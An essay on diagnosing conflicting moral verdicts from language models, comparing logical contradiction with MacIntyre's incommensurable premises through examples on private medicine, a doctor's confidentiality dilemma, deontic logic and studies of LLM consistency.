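# Contradiction or Incommensurable Premises? Diagnosing Conflict in the Moral Answers of Language Models

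## Two ways a language model's moral answers can conflict

People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice. A model sometimes approves of an act in one answer and condemns the same act in another. The obvious explanation is that the model has contradicted itself and one of its answers is wrong. In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described another kind of conflict, between people. Each side argues correctly from its own starting point, but the two sides share no standard for choosing between those starting points. MacIntyre called this incommensurability, adapting the term from the philosophy of science.

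Suppose somebody asks a model whether the law should allow private medical practice, in which doctors treat patients for a fee. The model answers no, because justice demands that everyone have an equal chance of treatment. The same person then asks the same question in a new session, and the model answers yes, because people may make whatever contracts they wish. This is a simplified version of one of the three debates that open *After Virtue*. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberalism*, gives both sides more fully.

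### Two valid arguments

As it stands, neither answer is quite an argument. "Justice demands an equal chance" leaves open what the law should do about arrangements that spoil the chance. MacIntyre allowed for gaps of this sort. In a passage that the blog post *Moral debate per Alasdair MacIntyre* (2020) reproduces, he holds that the arguments in such debates are either valid already or easy to make valid by expanding them. Expanded, the answer against private practice runs like this:

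- Moral premise: the law should allow a way of providing medical care if it leaves everyone an equal chance of treatment, and forbid it if it does not.
- Fact: private practice gives people who can pay a better chance of treatment than people who cannot.
- Verdict: the law should forbid private practice.

And the answer in favour:

- Moral premise: the law should allow people to make whatever contracts they wish.
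- Fact: private practice is a contract between a doctor and a patient who both wish to make it.
- Verdict: the law should allow private practice.

McGraw Hill's *Logic and Argumentation* defines an argument as valid if its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. We can check this by granting the premise and the fact and trying to deny the verdict. If the law should forbid every unequal way of providing care, and private practice is one, we cannot consistently say that the law should allow it. The second argument is also valid. If every contract people wish to make should be legal, and this is one of them, then it should be legal.

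A valid argument can still have a false premise. At least one of these two arguments must have one, since the law cannot be right both to allow private practice and to forbid it, and perhaps both do. Hardly anyone would accept the contract premise without a qualification, because it would cover contracts to commit murder. In the fuller version of the debate, people may do as they wish only if nobody else gets hurt. Private practice may well hurt others if it draws doctors away from the hospitals they use, and then part of the disagreement is about facts. The invented case leaves the qualification out so that the whole conflict lies in the moral premises.

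### Verdicts, premises and standards

A verdict is an answer's conclusion about an act, such as that it is permitted, forbidden, or required. A moral premise is the general moral claim that, together with the facts of the case, implies the verdict.

A contradiction is asserting and denying the same verdict about the same act in the same circumstances. If the user had asked on Monday about a country with a single hospital and on Tuesday about a country with hundreds, "no" and "yes" might both have been right.

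A shared standard is a principle or procedure acceptable to both sides that settles which premise prevails. Suppose people who defend equality and people who defend freedom of contract agreed that freedom of contract gives way when someone's life is at stake. They would then have a shared standard, and could find out how often lives depend on who may pay a doctor. "Equality matters more than freedom" would not be a shared standard, because only one side accepts it. In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, MacIntyre (2008) finds it paradoxical that people now argue about morality by appealing to an impersonal standard as if there were one, while their behaviour shows that they have no hope of changing an opponent's mind by argument.

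Incommensurable premises are rival moral premises that each validly support a different verdict, with no shared standard for deciding between them. MacIntyre gives a medical example in *What Has Ethics to Learn from Medical Ethics?* A retired widower drives a school bus, and the job is all he has left to care about. His doctor finds a serious heart condition and tells him to stop driving, but he refuses. One rule requires the doctor to keep a patient's confidence, and another requires him to prevent harm to the children on the bus. Philosophers can justify each rule well on its own, whether they start from duty or from good consequences. But according to MacIntyre, they cannot give a reason to prefer one rule when the two conflict.

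Many readers will think that the children obviously come first, and they may be right. If everyone who takes confidentiality seriously would agree, then there is a shared standard and the example fails. The claim that there is no shared standard needs evidence in each case. It also does not imply that both sides are equally right. MacIntyre thinks that questions about how to act have true answers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains that he came to hold that experience can show a whole way of reasoning to be inadequate.

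### Four combinations

Two answers can give the same verdict or different ones, and they can draw on the same moral premise or on rival ones. The private-medicine case has an example of each of the four combinations.

| Verdicts | Moral premises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Forbid it" both times, because paying patients get treated sooner and everyone should have an equal chance. |
| Same | Rival | "Allow it", once because people may make whatever contracts they wish, and once because paying patients only get nicer rooms, so that everyone's chance stays equal. |
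| Opposed | Same | "Forbid it", because paying patients get treated sooner; then "allow it", because they only get nicer rooms. Both answers rest on equal chances. |
| Opposed | Rival | "Forbid it", because everyone should have an equal chance; then "allow it", because people may make whatever contracts they wish. |

When two answers reach opposite verdicts from the same moral premise, there is an error that an outsider can find. Two valid arguments with the same moral premise and the same facts cannot reach opposite verdicts unless what they share is inconsistent. So either the answers make conflicting factual claims or one of them contains an invalid step. The answers in the table make conflicting factual claims, and an outsider could check the hospital's waiting lists to see which answer to reject.

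A model's moral answers can rest on conflicting premises even when their verdicts agree. Suppose the model says "allow it" on two occasions, once on grounds of equality and once on grounds of contracts. If the private clinics started selling earlier operations, the answer based on equality would have to change, but the one based on contracts would stay the same.

### One speaker, both diagnoses

Opposed verdicts from rival premises look like the pure case of incommensurability. They are also a contradiction, if a single speaker asserts both. Logic makes the point quickly, and a procedure from Google DeepMind helps to state it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted moral dilemmas with no easy compromise, so they had a language model extract candidates from four classic works of literature and write each one out in logical notation. A solver, which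 is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions. With P for the situation, D₁ and D₂ for the two duties, and ∧ for "and", they were:

- P ∧ D₁ is satisfiable (the first duty fits the situation);
- P ∧ D₂ is satisfiable (so does the second);
- P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is unsatisfiable (no course of action fulfils both).

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

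The two arguments about private practice have the same form. Let P be the two facts that private practice favours people who can pay and that it is a contract both parties want. Let D₁ be the premise about equal chances and D₂ the premise about contracts. D₁ and D₂ are each consistent with P, but all three together imply that the law must both forbid private practice and allow it. Without P, the two premises are consistent, because they don't conflict in a world where no contract that anyone wants gives anyone a better chance of treatment. A person could therefore believe both premises and contradict themselves only after learning how private clinics work.

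The solver cannot show that the premises are incommensurable. Suppose somebody has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. They can keep the promise or save the child, but not both, so the case meets all three conditions. Yet even people who take promises very seriously agree that saving the child matters more here. To establish incommensurability, we must also show that nothing acceptable from both sides ranks the premises.

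Both diagnoses can therefore apply to the same pair of answers. Two answers contradict each other when they cannot both be true. If they also rest on incommensurable premises, that explains why no argument both sides accept will settle which answer to keep.

In MacIntyre's debates, the egalitarian and the defender of free contracts are different people, so they can disagree without either contradicting themselves. A model's two sessions come from one program, but nothing said in the first need carry over into the second, so one could treat them as two speakers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) instead treats the model as a single thing with a single policy, meaning a function from situations to verdicts, or at least to a probability distribution over verdicts. That seems the better choice for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, because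 users cannot choose which session they get.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The verdicts vary because of the way a model writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sampling as the unsurprising reason why ChatGPT gives different results for the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, but commercial services still do not always return the same text.

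Sampling alone can make a model contradict itself, so a single pair of opposed answers is weak evidence of a deeper conflict. If a model forbids private practice with probability p and otherwise allows it, two fresh sessions disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 42 per cent for p = 0.7 and still 9.5 per cent for p = 0.95.

A model often gives its verdict before its reasons. Once it has randomly sampled "No", it continues with text that fits that answer, and an appeal to equal chances fits far better than an appeal to freedom of contract. The rival premise may therefore be a result of the sampling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) raise this possibility in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, noting that a model's explanations may rationalise a verdict instead of driving it.

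Wording also matters, because the model's probabilities depend on all the text so far. "Should the rich be able to buy their way to the front of the queue?" and "Should a doctor and a patient be free to agree on a fee?" can describe the same clinic, yet they may well draw different answers. Libert and colleagues consider a policy coherent if it gives the same verdict as long as the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and responds when one of them changes.

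In a consistency test, the tester applies that requirement by asking a model about the same or related cases several times and checking whether the answers fit together. Some answers will conflict even when the prompt stays the same, and the rate of these conflicts is the noise floor. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a change to the prompt changes the verdict. Only the amount by which it exceeds the noise floor is evidence that wording matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, ran each dilemma three times unaltered and used the most common verdict as the baseline before rewriting any of them. The measured effect of wording varies widely between studies. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrase alone shifted the rate of a verdict by as much as 99 percentage points, while it made almost no difference in the clinical cases of *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*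 (2026).

A test that records only verdicts will detect both kinds of opposed answers in the table but cannot tell them apart. It will also miss rival premises when the verdicts agree.

### What each diagnosis calls for

It matters which kind of conflict a developer is dealing with because the remedies differ. To resolve a contradiction, the developer corrects one of the answers. If both answers rest on the principle of equal chances, the developer can look up how private clinics treat their patients and train the model on the result. A user who got the wrong answer would have a reason to accept the correction after seeing the waiting lists.

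With incommensurable premises the developer can still make the answers match. Training the model to say "allow it" every time would do that, and the contradiction would be gone. But a user who starts from equality would have no more reason than before to accept the verdict, and the developer would have no reason to offer that such a user must recognise. Nor is steadiness a sign that the model now judges better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model whose verdicts became less dependent on the order of the options, while its accuracy at picking the morals of fables fell slightly. (The "validity" in their title means good judgment, not the logical kind.)

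Mistaking an ordinary contradiction for incommensurability also causes problems. The developer would then present "forbid it" and "allow it" as two respectable moral outlooks, when one of them rests on a false belief about who gets treated first.

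## The view that conflicting verdicts are a failure of consistency

Developers need a target before they can train a model to give good moral advice. Some want the model to do what its operator intends, while others want it to combine the preferences of everyone affected or to apply written principles. Libert and colleagues argue that every such target presupposes a coherent policy, in which verdicts depend only on the morally relevant features of a case. If that is right, conflicting verdicts on the same case are a fault, whatever reasons accompany them.

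### No target without a policy

When the model forbids private medical practice in one session and allows it in the next, one of the answers misses the developer's target. It is the second answer if the target is equal treatment, and the first if the target is freedom of contract. This argument doesn't depend on who is right about private practice, so people with very different moral views can accept it. This is why Libert and colleagues call coherence a floor for alignment and not a target. A model that always forbids private practice may be wrong every time, but a developer can at least discover the error and correct it.

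A model that gives erratic answers may or may not have a coherent underlying policy. If it has one, training might bring it out; otherwise, developers can only control the conditions under which people use the model.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, also treat internal coherence as a precursor to alignment. They note that the main schools of moral philosophy all require consistency. Deontology judges acts by rules, which must apply to everyone alike. Utilitarianism judges acts by their outcomes and needs a stable ordering of them. Virtue ethics, which starts from character, requires integrity. A model that reasons as a deontologist in one answer and a utilitarian in another therefore can't be defended on the grounds that both schools are respectable, since each school requires its followers to apply it consistently.

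Still, deciding which features are morally relevant can require a moral premise. Waiting times matter a great deal to someone who starts from equal chances but hardly at all to someone who starts from freedom of contract, so they may disagree about whether two descriptions with different waiting times present the same case. Libert and colleagues deal with this by making relevance depend on the target. Their argument is safest for changes that don't matter on any moral view, such as different punctuation.

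The argument also proves less than it seems to about repeated answers to an identical prompt. A developer might want the model to mirror a divided public, forbidding private practice in 60 per cent of sessions and allowing it in 40. Libert and colleagues list this kind of target under the name distributional pluralism. Such a policy could be stable, in that no rewording shifted the percentages, and still produce opposed verdicts. Libert and colleagues have a separate requirement, decisiveness, which counts verdicts near fifty-fifty against a model. But a developer who wanted to mirror the public would reject that requirement, so it cannot follow merely from having a target. An objection to these opposed verdicts has to rest on how they affect the people who receive them.

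### One user, one answer

In the earlier example, a doctor's patient has a serious heart condition and refuses to stop driving a school bus. Suppose the doctor asks a model whether to warn the school, and the answer is "warn them" in 70 per cent of sessions and "keep the confidence" in the rest. The doctor sees only one answer, with a sensible argument attached and no sign that another session might have produced the opposite. If a thousand doctors in the same position follow the answers they get, about 700 will report their patients and about 300 will not, and nothing about the patients or the children explains the difference.

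Mirroring public opinion does not excuse a model's conflicting verdicts, because a doctor who consults the model sees only one of them. A newspaper can print letters from both sides because its readers see both.

Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT gave users inconsistent advice on trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The advice shifted users' own judgments more than they realized. People who don't notice an influence have little reason to open a second session and check whether the advice changes.

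### When "ought" and "ought not" contradict each other

"You may warn the school" and "you must not warn the school" contradict each other, because an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden. "You ought to warn the school" and "you ought not to warn the school" are less straightforward. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes OA for "the agent ought to do A" and ¬ for "not". The denial of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that the agent ought to do A", but the opposed verdict is O¬A, "the agent ought not to do A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that OA and O¬A do not contradict each other by themselves. They do if we add the principle that ought excludes ought-not (if OA, then ¬O¬A). The verdicts on private practice need this principle too, since saying that the law should forbid something means that it should not allow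 it.

Standard deontic logic takes the principle as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains it with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. An agent ought to do A if A happens in every acceptable world, and the logic assumes that at least one world is acceptable. If OA and O¬A were both true, the agent would both do A and not do A in that world, which is impossible. Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas can reject the assumption, because on their view a dilemma is a situation in which nothing the agent can do is acceptable.

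The doctor's duties don't have the form OA and O¬A to begin with. Let A be keeping the confidence and B be warning the school. The duties are OA and OB, and the doctor cannot do both. *Moral Dilemmas* gives two ways of deriving a contradiction from this. One combines "ought excludes ought-not" with the principle that an obligation to do something extends to whatever doing it necessarily involves:

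1. The doctor ought to keep the confidence (OA) and ought to warn the school (OB).
2. Warning the school necessarily involves not keeping the confidence.
3. So the doctor ought not to keep the confidence (O¬A).
4. But the doctor ought to keep it, and ought excludes ought-not, so it is not the case that the doctor ought not to keep it (¬O¬A).

Line 4 denies line 3. The other derivation uses the principles that oughts combine, which philosophers call agglomeration, and that ought implies can:

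1. The doctor ought to keep the confidence (OA) and ought to warn the school (OB).
2. Oughts combine, so the doctor ought to do both: O(A ∧ B).
3. The doctor cannot do both.
4. Ought implies can, so it is not the case that the doctor ought to do both: ¬O(A ∧ B).

Line 4 contradicts line 2, so anyone who thinks the doctor really has both obligations must give up at least one principle from each derivation. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) considers that too much to give up and argues that an adequate moral theory must rule out genuine dilemmas.

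### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose an adviser asserts both "the doctor ought to warn the school" and "it is not the case that the doctor ought to warn the school". From the first statement we can infer "either the doctor ought to warn the school or the moon is made of cheese", because an either-or statement is true if one of its parts is. The adviser's second statement rules out the part about the school, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, in the twelfth century.

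Without the rule that ought excludes ought-not, standard deontic logic still can't handle conflicting obligations. The remaining rules combine OA and O¬A into O(A ∧ ¬A), an obligation to do the impossible. Everything follows from A ∧ ¬A, and whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. So the doctor ought to do everything, including poison the patient. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

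In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a principle called explosion. If a model contradicts itself about a bus driver, anyone who treats its answers as a body of advice and reasons from them classically can derive support for every course of action, so the advice rules none out. Explosion does not predict what the model will write next. People also reason with inconsistent theories without accepting everything that classically follows. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom held that an orbiting electron radiates no energy, while the equations it relied on implied that the electron must, and physicists did not conclude that every claim was true.

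### Williams and Marcus on conflicting duties

In the 1960s, philosophers began to question whether conflicting oughts are a defect. In *Ethical Consistency*, Bernard Williams (1965) compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false and should be given up, but when two desires conflict, the one we do not act on may persist as regret. Williams thought moral conflict was more like a conflict of desires. A doctor who warns the school may reasonably regret betraying the patient, which would be odd if the duty of confidence had turned out to be a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief as eliminable, but does not require us to see ethical conflicts that way.

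Williams kept "ought implies can" and rejected the principle that oughts combine. He argued that people who know they are in such a conflict think that they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both. Rejecting the principle blocks the derivation that relies on combining oughts, but not the other one. It also blocks some good reasoning, as *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) shows with an example from the philosopher John Horty. By law, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Clearly Smith ought to perform alternative service, but we reach that conclusion only by combining the two oughts. Beirlaen proposes combining oughts only when the agent can fulfil them together. This preserves the inference about Smith and still leaves the doctor with two separate duties.

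Williams's defence does not cover a model that reaches opposed verdicts from the same premise and the same facts. He was writing about duties that clash because of circumstances, as the doctor's do because the driver will not stop. Beirlaen adds that when no separate considerations support an ought and an ought-not, only an inconsistent guide could produce both.

Opposed verdicts from rival premises look more promising, but a verdict is not a duty. Philosophers distinguish a prima facie obligation, which a weightier one can override, from what an agent ought to do all things considered, and a user who asks what to do wants the latter. "Confidentiality counts against warning the school" and "the children's safety counts in favour" are compatible, and a sensible doctor believes both. "All things considered, warn them" and "all things considered, do not" are much harder to accept together. One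 defence of standard deontic logic is that it only ever concerned all-things-considered obligations.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the principles themselves. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A code that forbids all blood sports and requires foxhunting fails this test. The doctor's rules pass, because there could be a world where dangerous drivers always stop when their doctors ask. The premises about equal chances and free contracts also pass, since they clash only because of how private clinics work.

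Marcus seems to be right about this, so a developer cannot infer from a model's opposed verdicts on one case that its principles are inconsistent. The principles may be consistent and still clash in the circumstances of that case.

### Guidance in this world

Knowing that two obligations could both be met in other circumstances is little comfort to the person who has to act. *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures secret and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. The lawyer could meet both obligations if clients never lied under oath, but this client has just done so.

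Marcus's answer, as Greenspan (1983) summarises it, is that a moral code can still guide action if it includes a second-order principle requiring people to avoid situations in which their duties conflict. A hospital might follow this principle by informing bus drivers, before any examination, that its doctors report dangerous heart conditions. This would help doctors in future cases, but not the doctor asking the model today, who already faces the conflict.

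Even if the doctor's case is a genuine dilemma, that does not justify the model in answering "warn them" one day and "keep the confidence" the next. The accurate answer in every session would be that both duties bind and neither overrides the other. Each of the opposed verdicts leaves out one of the duties. Williams and Marcus may therefore give a developer a reason to change the model's answer, but not to let it vary. Libert and colleagues' requirements allow for such an answer, since a model that consistently defers to a human counts as decisive.

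Some variation is harmless. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist say the rescuer ought to save one or the other, and most people would agree. A model that suggests saving one person today and the other tomorrow misleads nobody if it presents each choice as permissible rather than required. Variation between "allow it" and "forbid it" cannot be harmless in this way, because one answer recommends a law that the other condemns.

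### A logic for several speakers

A model's sessions can still be treated as different speakers, using Stanisław Jaśkowski's discussive logic. In *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948), Jaśkowski wanted to describe discussions in which each participant is consistent but the participants disagree. De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic* explains that an assertion in this logic carries the implicit reservation that it is true according to some participant. Formally, each speaker gets a possible world, and a statement holds in the discussion if it is true in at least one of these worlds.

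In this logic, "The law should allow private practice" can hold because Monday's session contains it, and its denial can hold because Tuesday's session contains that. Their conjunction does not hold, since neither session contains both, so unrelated claims do not follow from the conflict. A single answer that contradicted itself would still entail every claim. Omori and Sedlár describe the logic as a formalisation of the minutes of a discussion.

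Minutes that treat each session as a separate speaker are a fair way to record what a model has said, but they are hard to reason from. Suppose the model says on Monday that the law should forbid whatever spoils equal chances, and on Tuesday that private practice spoils them. We cannot combine these premises to conclude that the law should forbid private practice, because the minutes attribute them to different speakers. Minutes also don't show who is right. An answer based on a misreading of the waiting lists is recorded in the same way as one based on a correct reading. The doctor would learn that one speaker was for warning the school and another against, and would still have to decide what to do about the driver.

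## MacIntyre's view that rival premises lack a shared standard

In the second chapter of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre argues that people who debate large moral questions often have no way to settle their disagreement. He starts from three debates: one about war, one about abortion, and one about private medicine and private schools.

In the debate about war, a pacifist argues that a just war must do more good than harm and spare civilians, and that nobody should fight a modern war because nobody can predict how far it will escalate or keep civilians out of it. A defender of deterrence answers that a country keeps the peace only by convincing possible aggressors that it will fight, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A revolutionary condemns wars between great powers but supports wars that free oppressed peoples. In the debate about medicine and schools, which is the fuller version of the private-practice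 case, the egalitarian also wants to abolish private schools, and the defender of free contracts also wants to abolish the licensing of doctors.

### Three arguments about abortion

The debate about abortion repays a closer look. With a few unstated steps filled in, one speaker appeals to rights over one's own body:

- People have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies.
- Early in pregnancy, the embryo is part of the mother's body.
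- So a mother may decide for herself whether to have an abortion, and the law should allow it.

Another appeals to the Golden Rule:

- I may not deny to others a right that I claim for myself.
- I claim a right to life that reaches back before my birth, since I cannot will that my mother had aborted me.
- So I must deny that mothers have a general right to abortion.

And another appeals to the wrongness of murder:

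- Murder, the taking of innocent life, is wrong, and the law should prohibit it.
- An embryo is an identifiable individual, and its life is innocent if any life is.
- So abortion is wrong, and the law should prohibit it.

The speaker who appeals to the Golden Rule and the one who appeals to the wrongness of murder agree that abortion is generally wrong but disagree about the law. MacIntyre has the Golden Rule speaker add that opposing abortion does not commit anyone to banning it.

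Biologists could not settle the middle line of each argument, even though that line looks like a statement of fact. Two people could know all the embryology there is and still disagree about whether an embryo is part of its mother's body or a separate individual. So real moral arguments don't always divide neatly into a moral premise and the facts.

### What the debates have in common

The first of three features MacIntyre finds in all of these debates is that the arguments are valid but start from incommensurable premises. *How can traditions be commensurable* (2018) traces his use of the word to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses a different matter, the incomparability of two options, such as a career in law and one in philosophy.) MacIntyre thinks the premises lack a shared standard because they use different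 kinds of moral concept. The pacifist talks about justice and innocence, and the defender of deterrence about success and survival. *Alasdair MacIntyre After Virtue*, a collection of extracts, reproduces a passage in which he says that we can argue back from our verdicts to our premises, but there the argument stops and each side can only assert its own premise against the other's.

The arguments in all three debates are also impersonal, meaning that each is meant to give you a reason to act no matter who makes it. If you ask why you should do something, "Because it is your duty" is meant to be a reason of this kind, while "Because I want you to" gives you a reason only if you love, fear or work for the speaker.

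Finally, the premises have different historical origins. The pacifist's idea of justice goes back to Aristotle's account of the virtues, while the case for deterrence descends from Machiavelli. *After Virtue* traces the premises of the abortion debate in a similar way, in a passage that *Moral debate per Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes. The rights come from John Locke, the test of what one can will from Immanuel Kant, and the appeal to moral law from Thomas Aquinas. Different origins don't prove that two premises cannot be reconciled, since Aquinas combined Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's. But different origins make it less surprising that nobody has a rule for weighing one premise against the other, because the people who developed the concepts were not in the same discussion.

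### Why the diagnosis reaches a single speaker

MacIntyre also applies the diagnosis to the arguments people have with themselves. If I have no reasons that would compel my opponent, he says, then I had no such reasons when I made up my own mind, and my position must seem to rest on a decision I made without them. *After Virtue, Chapter 2* (2025), a set of reading notes, describes the result as a fear that our own moral arguments lack a rational foundation.

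This seems too quick. My opponent may be stubborn, or may not have understood me. A nurse with thirty years in public hospitals may have excellent reasons for her view of private practice but be unable to explain them in an evening.

The impersonal form of moral argument partly supports MacIntyre's inference from the lack of a shared standard to private arbitrariness. If "everyone should have an equal chance of treatment" is a reason whose force does not depend on who hears it, it cannot be decisive for me and empty for you once we have both understood it. Either it should move us both, or something other than its force as a reason moved me. MacIntyre cautiously concludes that there is at least the appearance of private arbitrariness.

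Incommensurability therefore does not require two people. Someone who is drawn to both equal chances and free contracts, and has no standard for choosing between them, might settle on equal chances at twenty and never change their mind. Their consistency would hide that they could just as well have chosen free contracts. A model that appeals to equal chances on Monday and to free contracts on Tuesday may also lack a reason for its choice, but its inconsistency makes this visible.

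### Words that outlived their practices

MacIntyre explains how people came to argue like this by imagining a catastrophe. Mobs wreck the laboratories and burn the books. Generations later, people try to revive science from half-burnt pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. They argue about relativity and recite parts of the periodic table, but they have lost the theories and experiments that gave the words their meaning. MacIntyre hypothesizes that moral language is now in a similar state. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline for students, traces the story to Walter M. Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*.

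Later in the book, MacIntyre gives a real example. Captain Cook's sailors asked Polynesians why men and women could not eat together, and learned only that it was taboo. MacIntyre suggests that the taboos had once rested on beliefs that made sense of them, and that by Cook's time people had forgotten the beliefs but kept the rules. About forty years later, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii with little fuss.

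In MacIntyre's view, European moral words also once had a background. If somebody is a sea captain, we can still infer some of what they ought to do, because the job has a purpose. Aristotle and his medieval followers thought that human beings had a purpose too, and that the virtues were the qualities they needed to achieve it. Later philosophers gave up the idea of a human purpose but kept many of the rules, so they had to find a new justification for them. They proposed several that don't fit together, such as happiness, rational consistency and natural rights.

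Historians can dispute nearly all of this. People who agreed that human life had a purpose still quarrelled violently about what that purpose required. But a reader can reject the history and still find the diagnosis useful, because whether two premises share a standard does not depend on the history behind them.

### Why MacIntyre is not an emotivist

Emotivists have a simpler explanation for endless moral argument. In their view, someone who makes a moral judgment is only expressing an attitude and trying to produce the same attitude in others. Mahon's *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* traces the theory to Cambridge in the 1920s, when C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards argued that "good", as the philosopher G. E. Moore used it, referred to nothing. Another Cambridge philosopher, C. D. Broad, illustrated the idea by translating "That is good" as "That's an act of self-sacrifice. Hurrah!" If emotivists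 are right, a model's two answers about private practice amount to disapproval and approval, and they lack a shared standard only in the sense that two people's favourite colours do.

MacIntyre rejects emotivism as a theory of what moral words mean. Whether "I approve of this" gives you a reason depends on who I am, but "this is good" is meant to give you a reason whoever says it, so the two cannot mean the same thing. Emotivists also have to explain what kind of approval moral judgments express, and if they answer "moral approval", their account is circular. The feeling behind a sentence also doesn't show what the sentence means. When a furious schoolmaster shouts "seven times seven equals forty-nine" at a pupil, he is venting his anger, but the sentence is still about numbers.

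MacIntyre thinks, however, that the emotivists noticed something real about the people around them. Moore had taught his admirers that goodness is a property they could perceive directly but could not prove. John Maynard Keynes recalled that whoever spoke with the most conviction won their discussions, and that Moore was effective at gasping in disbelief. In MacIntyre's view, they were pressing their preferences on one another while believing they were detecting goodness. He writes that emotivism "has become embodied in our culture," meaning that people use moral words to claim an impersonal authority they cannot back up.

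Emotivists hold that no standard has ever existed for settling moral disagreements that are not about facts. MacIntyre holds that only some arguments lack such a standard, so we have to examine each one.

### Four conditions

To examine a pair of answers, we need conditions that don't rely on MacIntyre's history. His account suggests four:

1. **Consistency.** The premises of each answer, moral and factual, can all be true together.
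2. **Validity.** Each set of premises implies its own verdict, and the two verdicts conflict.
3. **Different concepts.** The moral premises use different moral concepts, such as equality and liberty.
4. **No compelling reason.** Neither side can offer a reason that the other must accept by its own standards.

A logician can check consistency and validity once the arguments are written out in full. Deciding whether the concepts differ takes more judgment. It is hardest to establish that there is no compelling reason, because failing to find one is convincing only to the extent that the search was thorough.

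Suppose the egalitarian reminds the defender of free contracts that a contract signed under duress does not bind, which the defender already believes. The egalitarian then points out that a patient in agony will agree to any fee. The defender now has a reason, by their own standards, to stop treating emergency care as a matter of free contract. Someone who had called the premises incommensurable before this exchange would have been wrong about emergencies.

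MacIntyre moves quickly from observing that the concepts differ to claiming that nobody can weigh one against the other. Keeping a promise to have lunch with someone and saving a drowning child also involve different concepts, yet nearly everyone can rank them.

### How one side can defeat the other

MacIntyre still thinks that people can rationally change sides, and he had already described how in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative and the philosophy of science* (1977). The essay opens with ordinary shocks, such as when a man who believed his colleagues valued him highly is suddenly fired. The evidence that had seemed to support his belief turns out to allow another reading. His crisis ends when he can tell a new story that explains both why his old belief was reasonable and how it misled him.

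Whole traditions of thought can go through the same thing. Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, gives two conditions under which MacIntyre thinks it rational to leave one scheme of ideas for another. The new scheme must solve problems that the old one's adherents acknowledged but could not solve, and it must explain why they got stuck where they did.

The history of astronomy, which MacIntyre discusses in the essay, has a clear case. Planets sometimes appear to loop backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre gave each planet an extra circle to produce the loops. They could see that the timing of the loops was tied to the Sun's position, but they couldn't explain why. If the Earth goes round the Sun, we should expect to see these loops from a moving Earth, with exactly that timing. Someone who had always believed that the Earth stood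 still could recognise the problem as their own and see why they had been unable to solve it.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre extended this account to traditions of thought about justice. He argues that Aristotle's tradition defeats its modern rivals in ethics. Modern philosophers set out to justify moral rules to every rational person, and they still cannot convince one another. MacIntyre thinks this is because they inherited rules that made sense only as a guide to fulfilling the purpose of human life, and then rejected the idea that human life has a purpose.

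A follower of Kant is unlikely to accept this. People can fail to be convinced by a sound argument, so continued disagreement does not show that the Kantian has failed by Kantian standards. Astronomers who predict that Mars will be in one place and find it in another have to admit that something is wrong. Moral theories seldom make predictions that can be shown to be wrong so clearly. MacIntyre has described how one side could defeat the other, but agreed examples are much easier to find in science than in ethics.

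MacIntyre's account implies that incommensurability can be temporary. He says that the most anyone can claim for a view is that it is the best account so far. A tester comparing two premises can likewise say only that nobody has yet found a reason that both sides must accept.

### Davidson on understanding a rival

Some philosophers doubt that incommensurability makes sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we could never recognise a way of thinking radically different from our own. If a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, goes by and your friend says "Look at that handsome yawl", your friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, which looks similar, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can weigh these possibilities only because you assume that your friend sees the same boat you do and is right about most other things.

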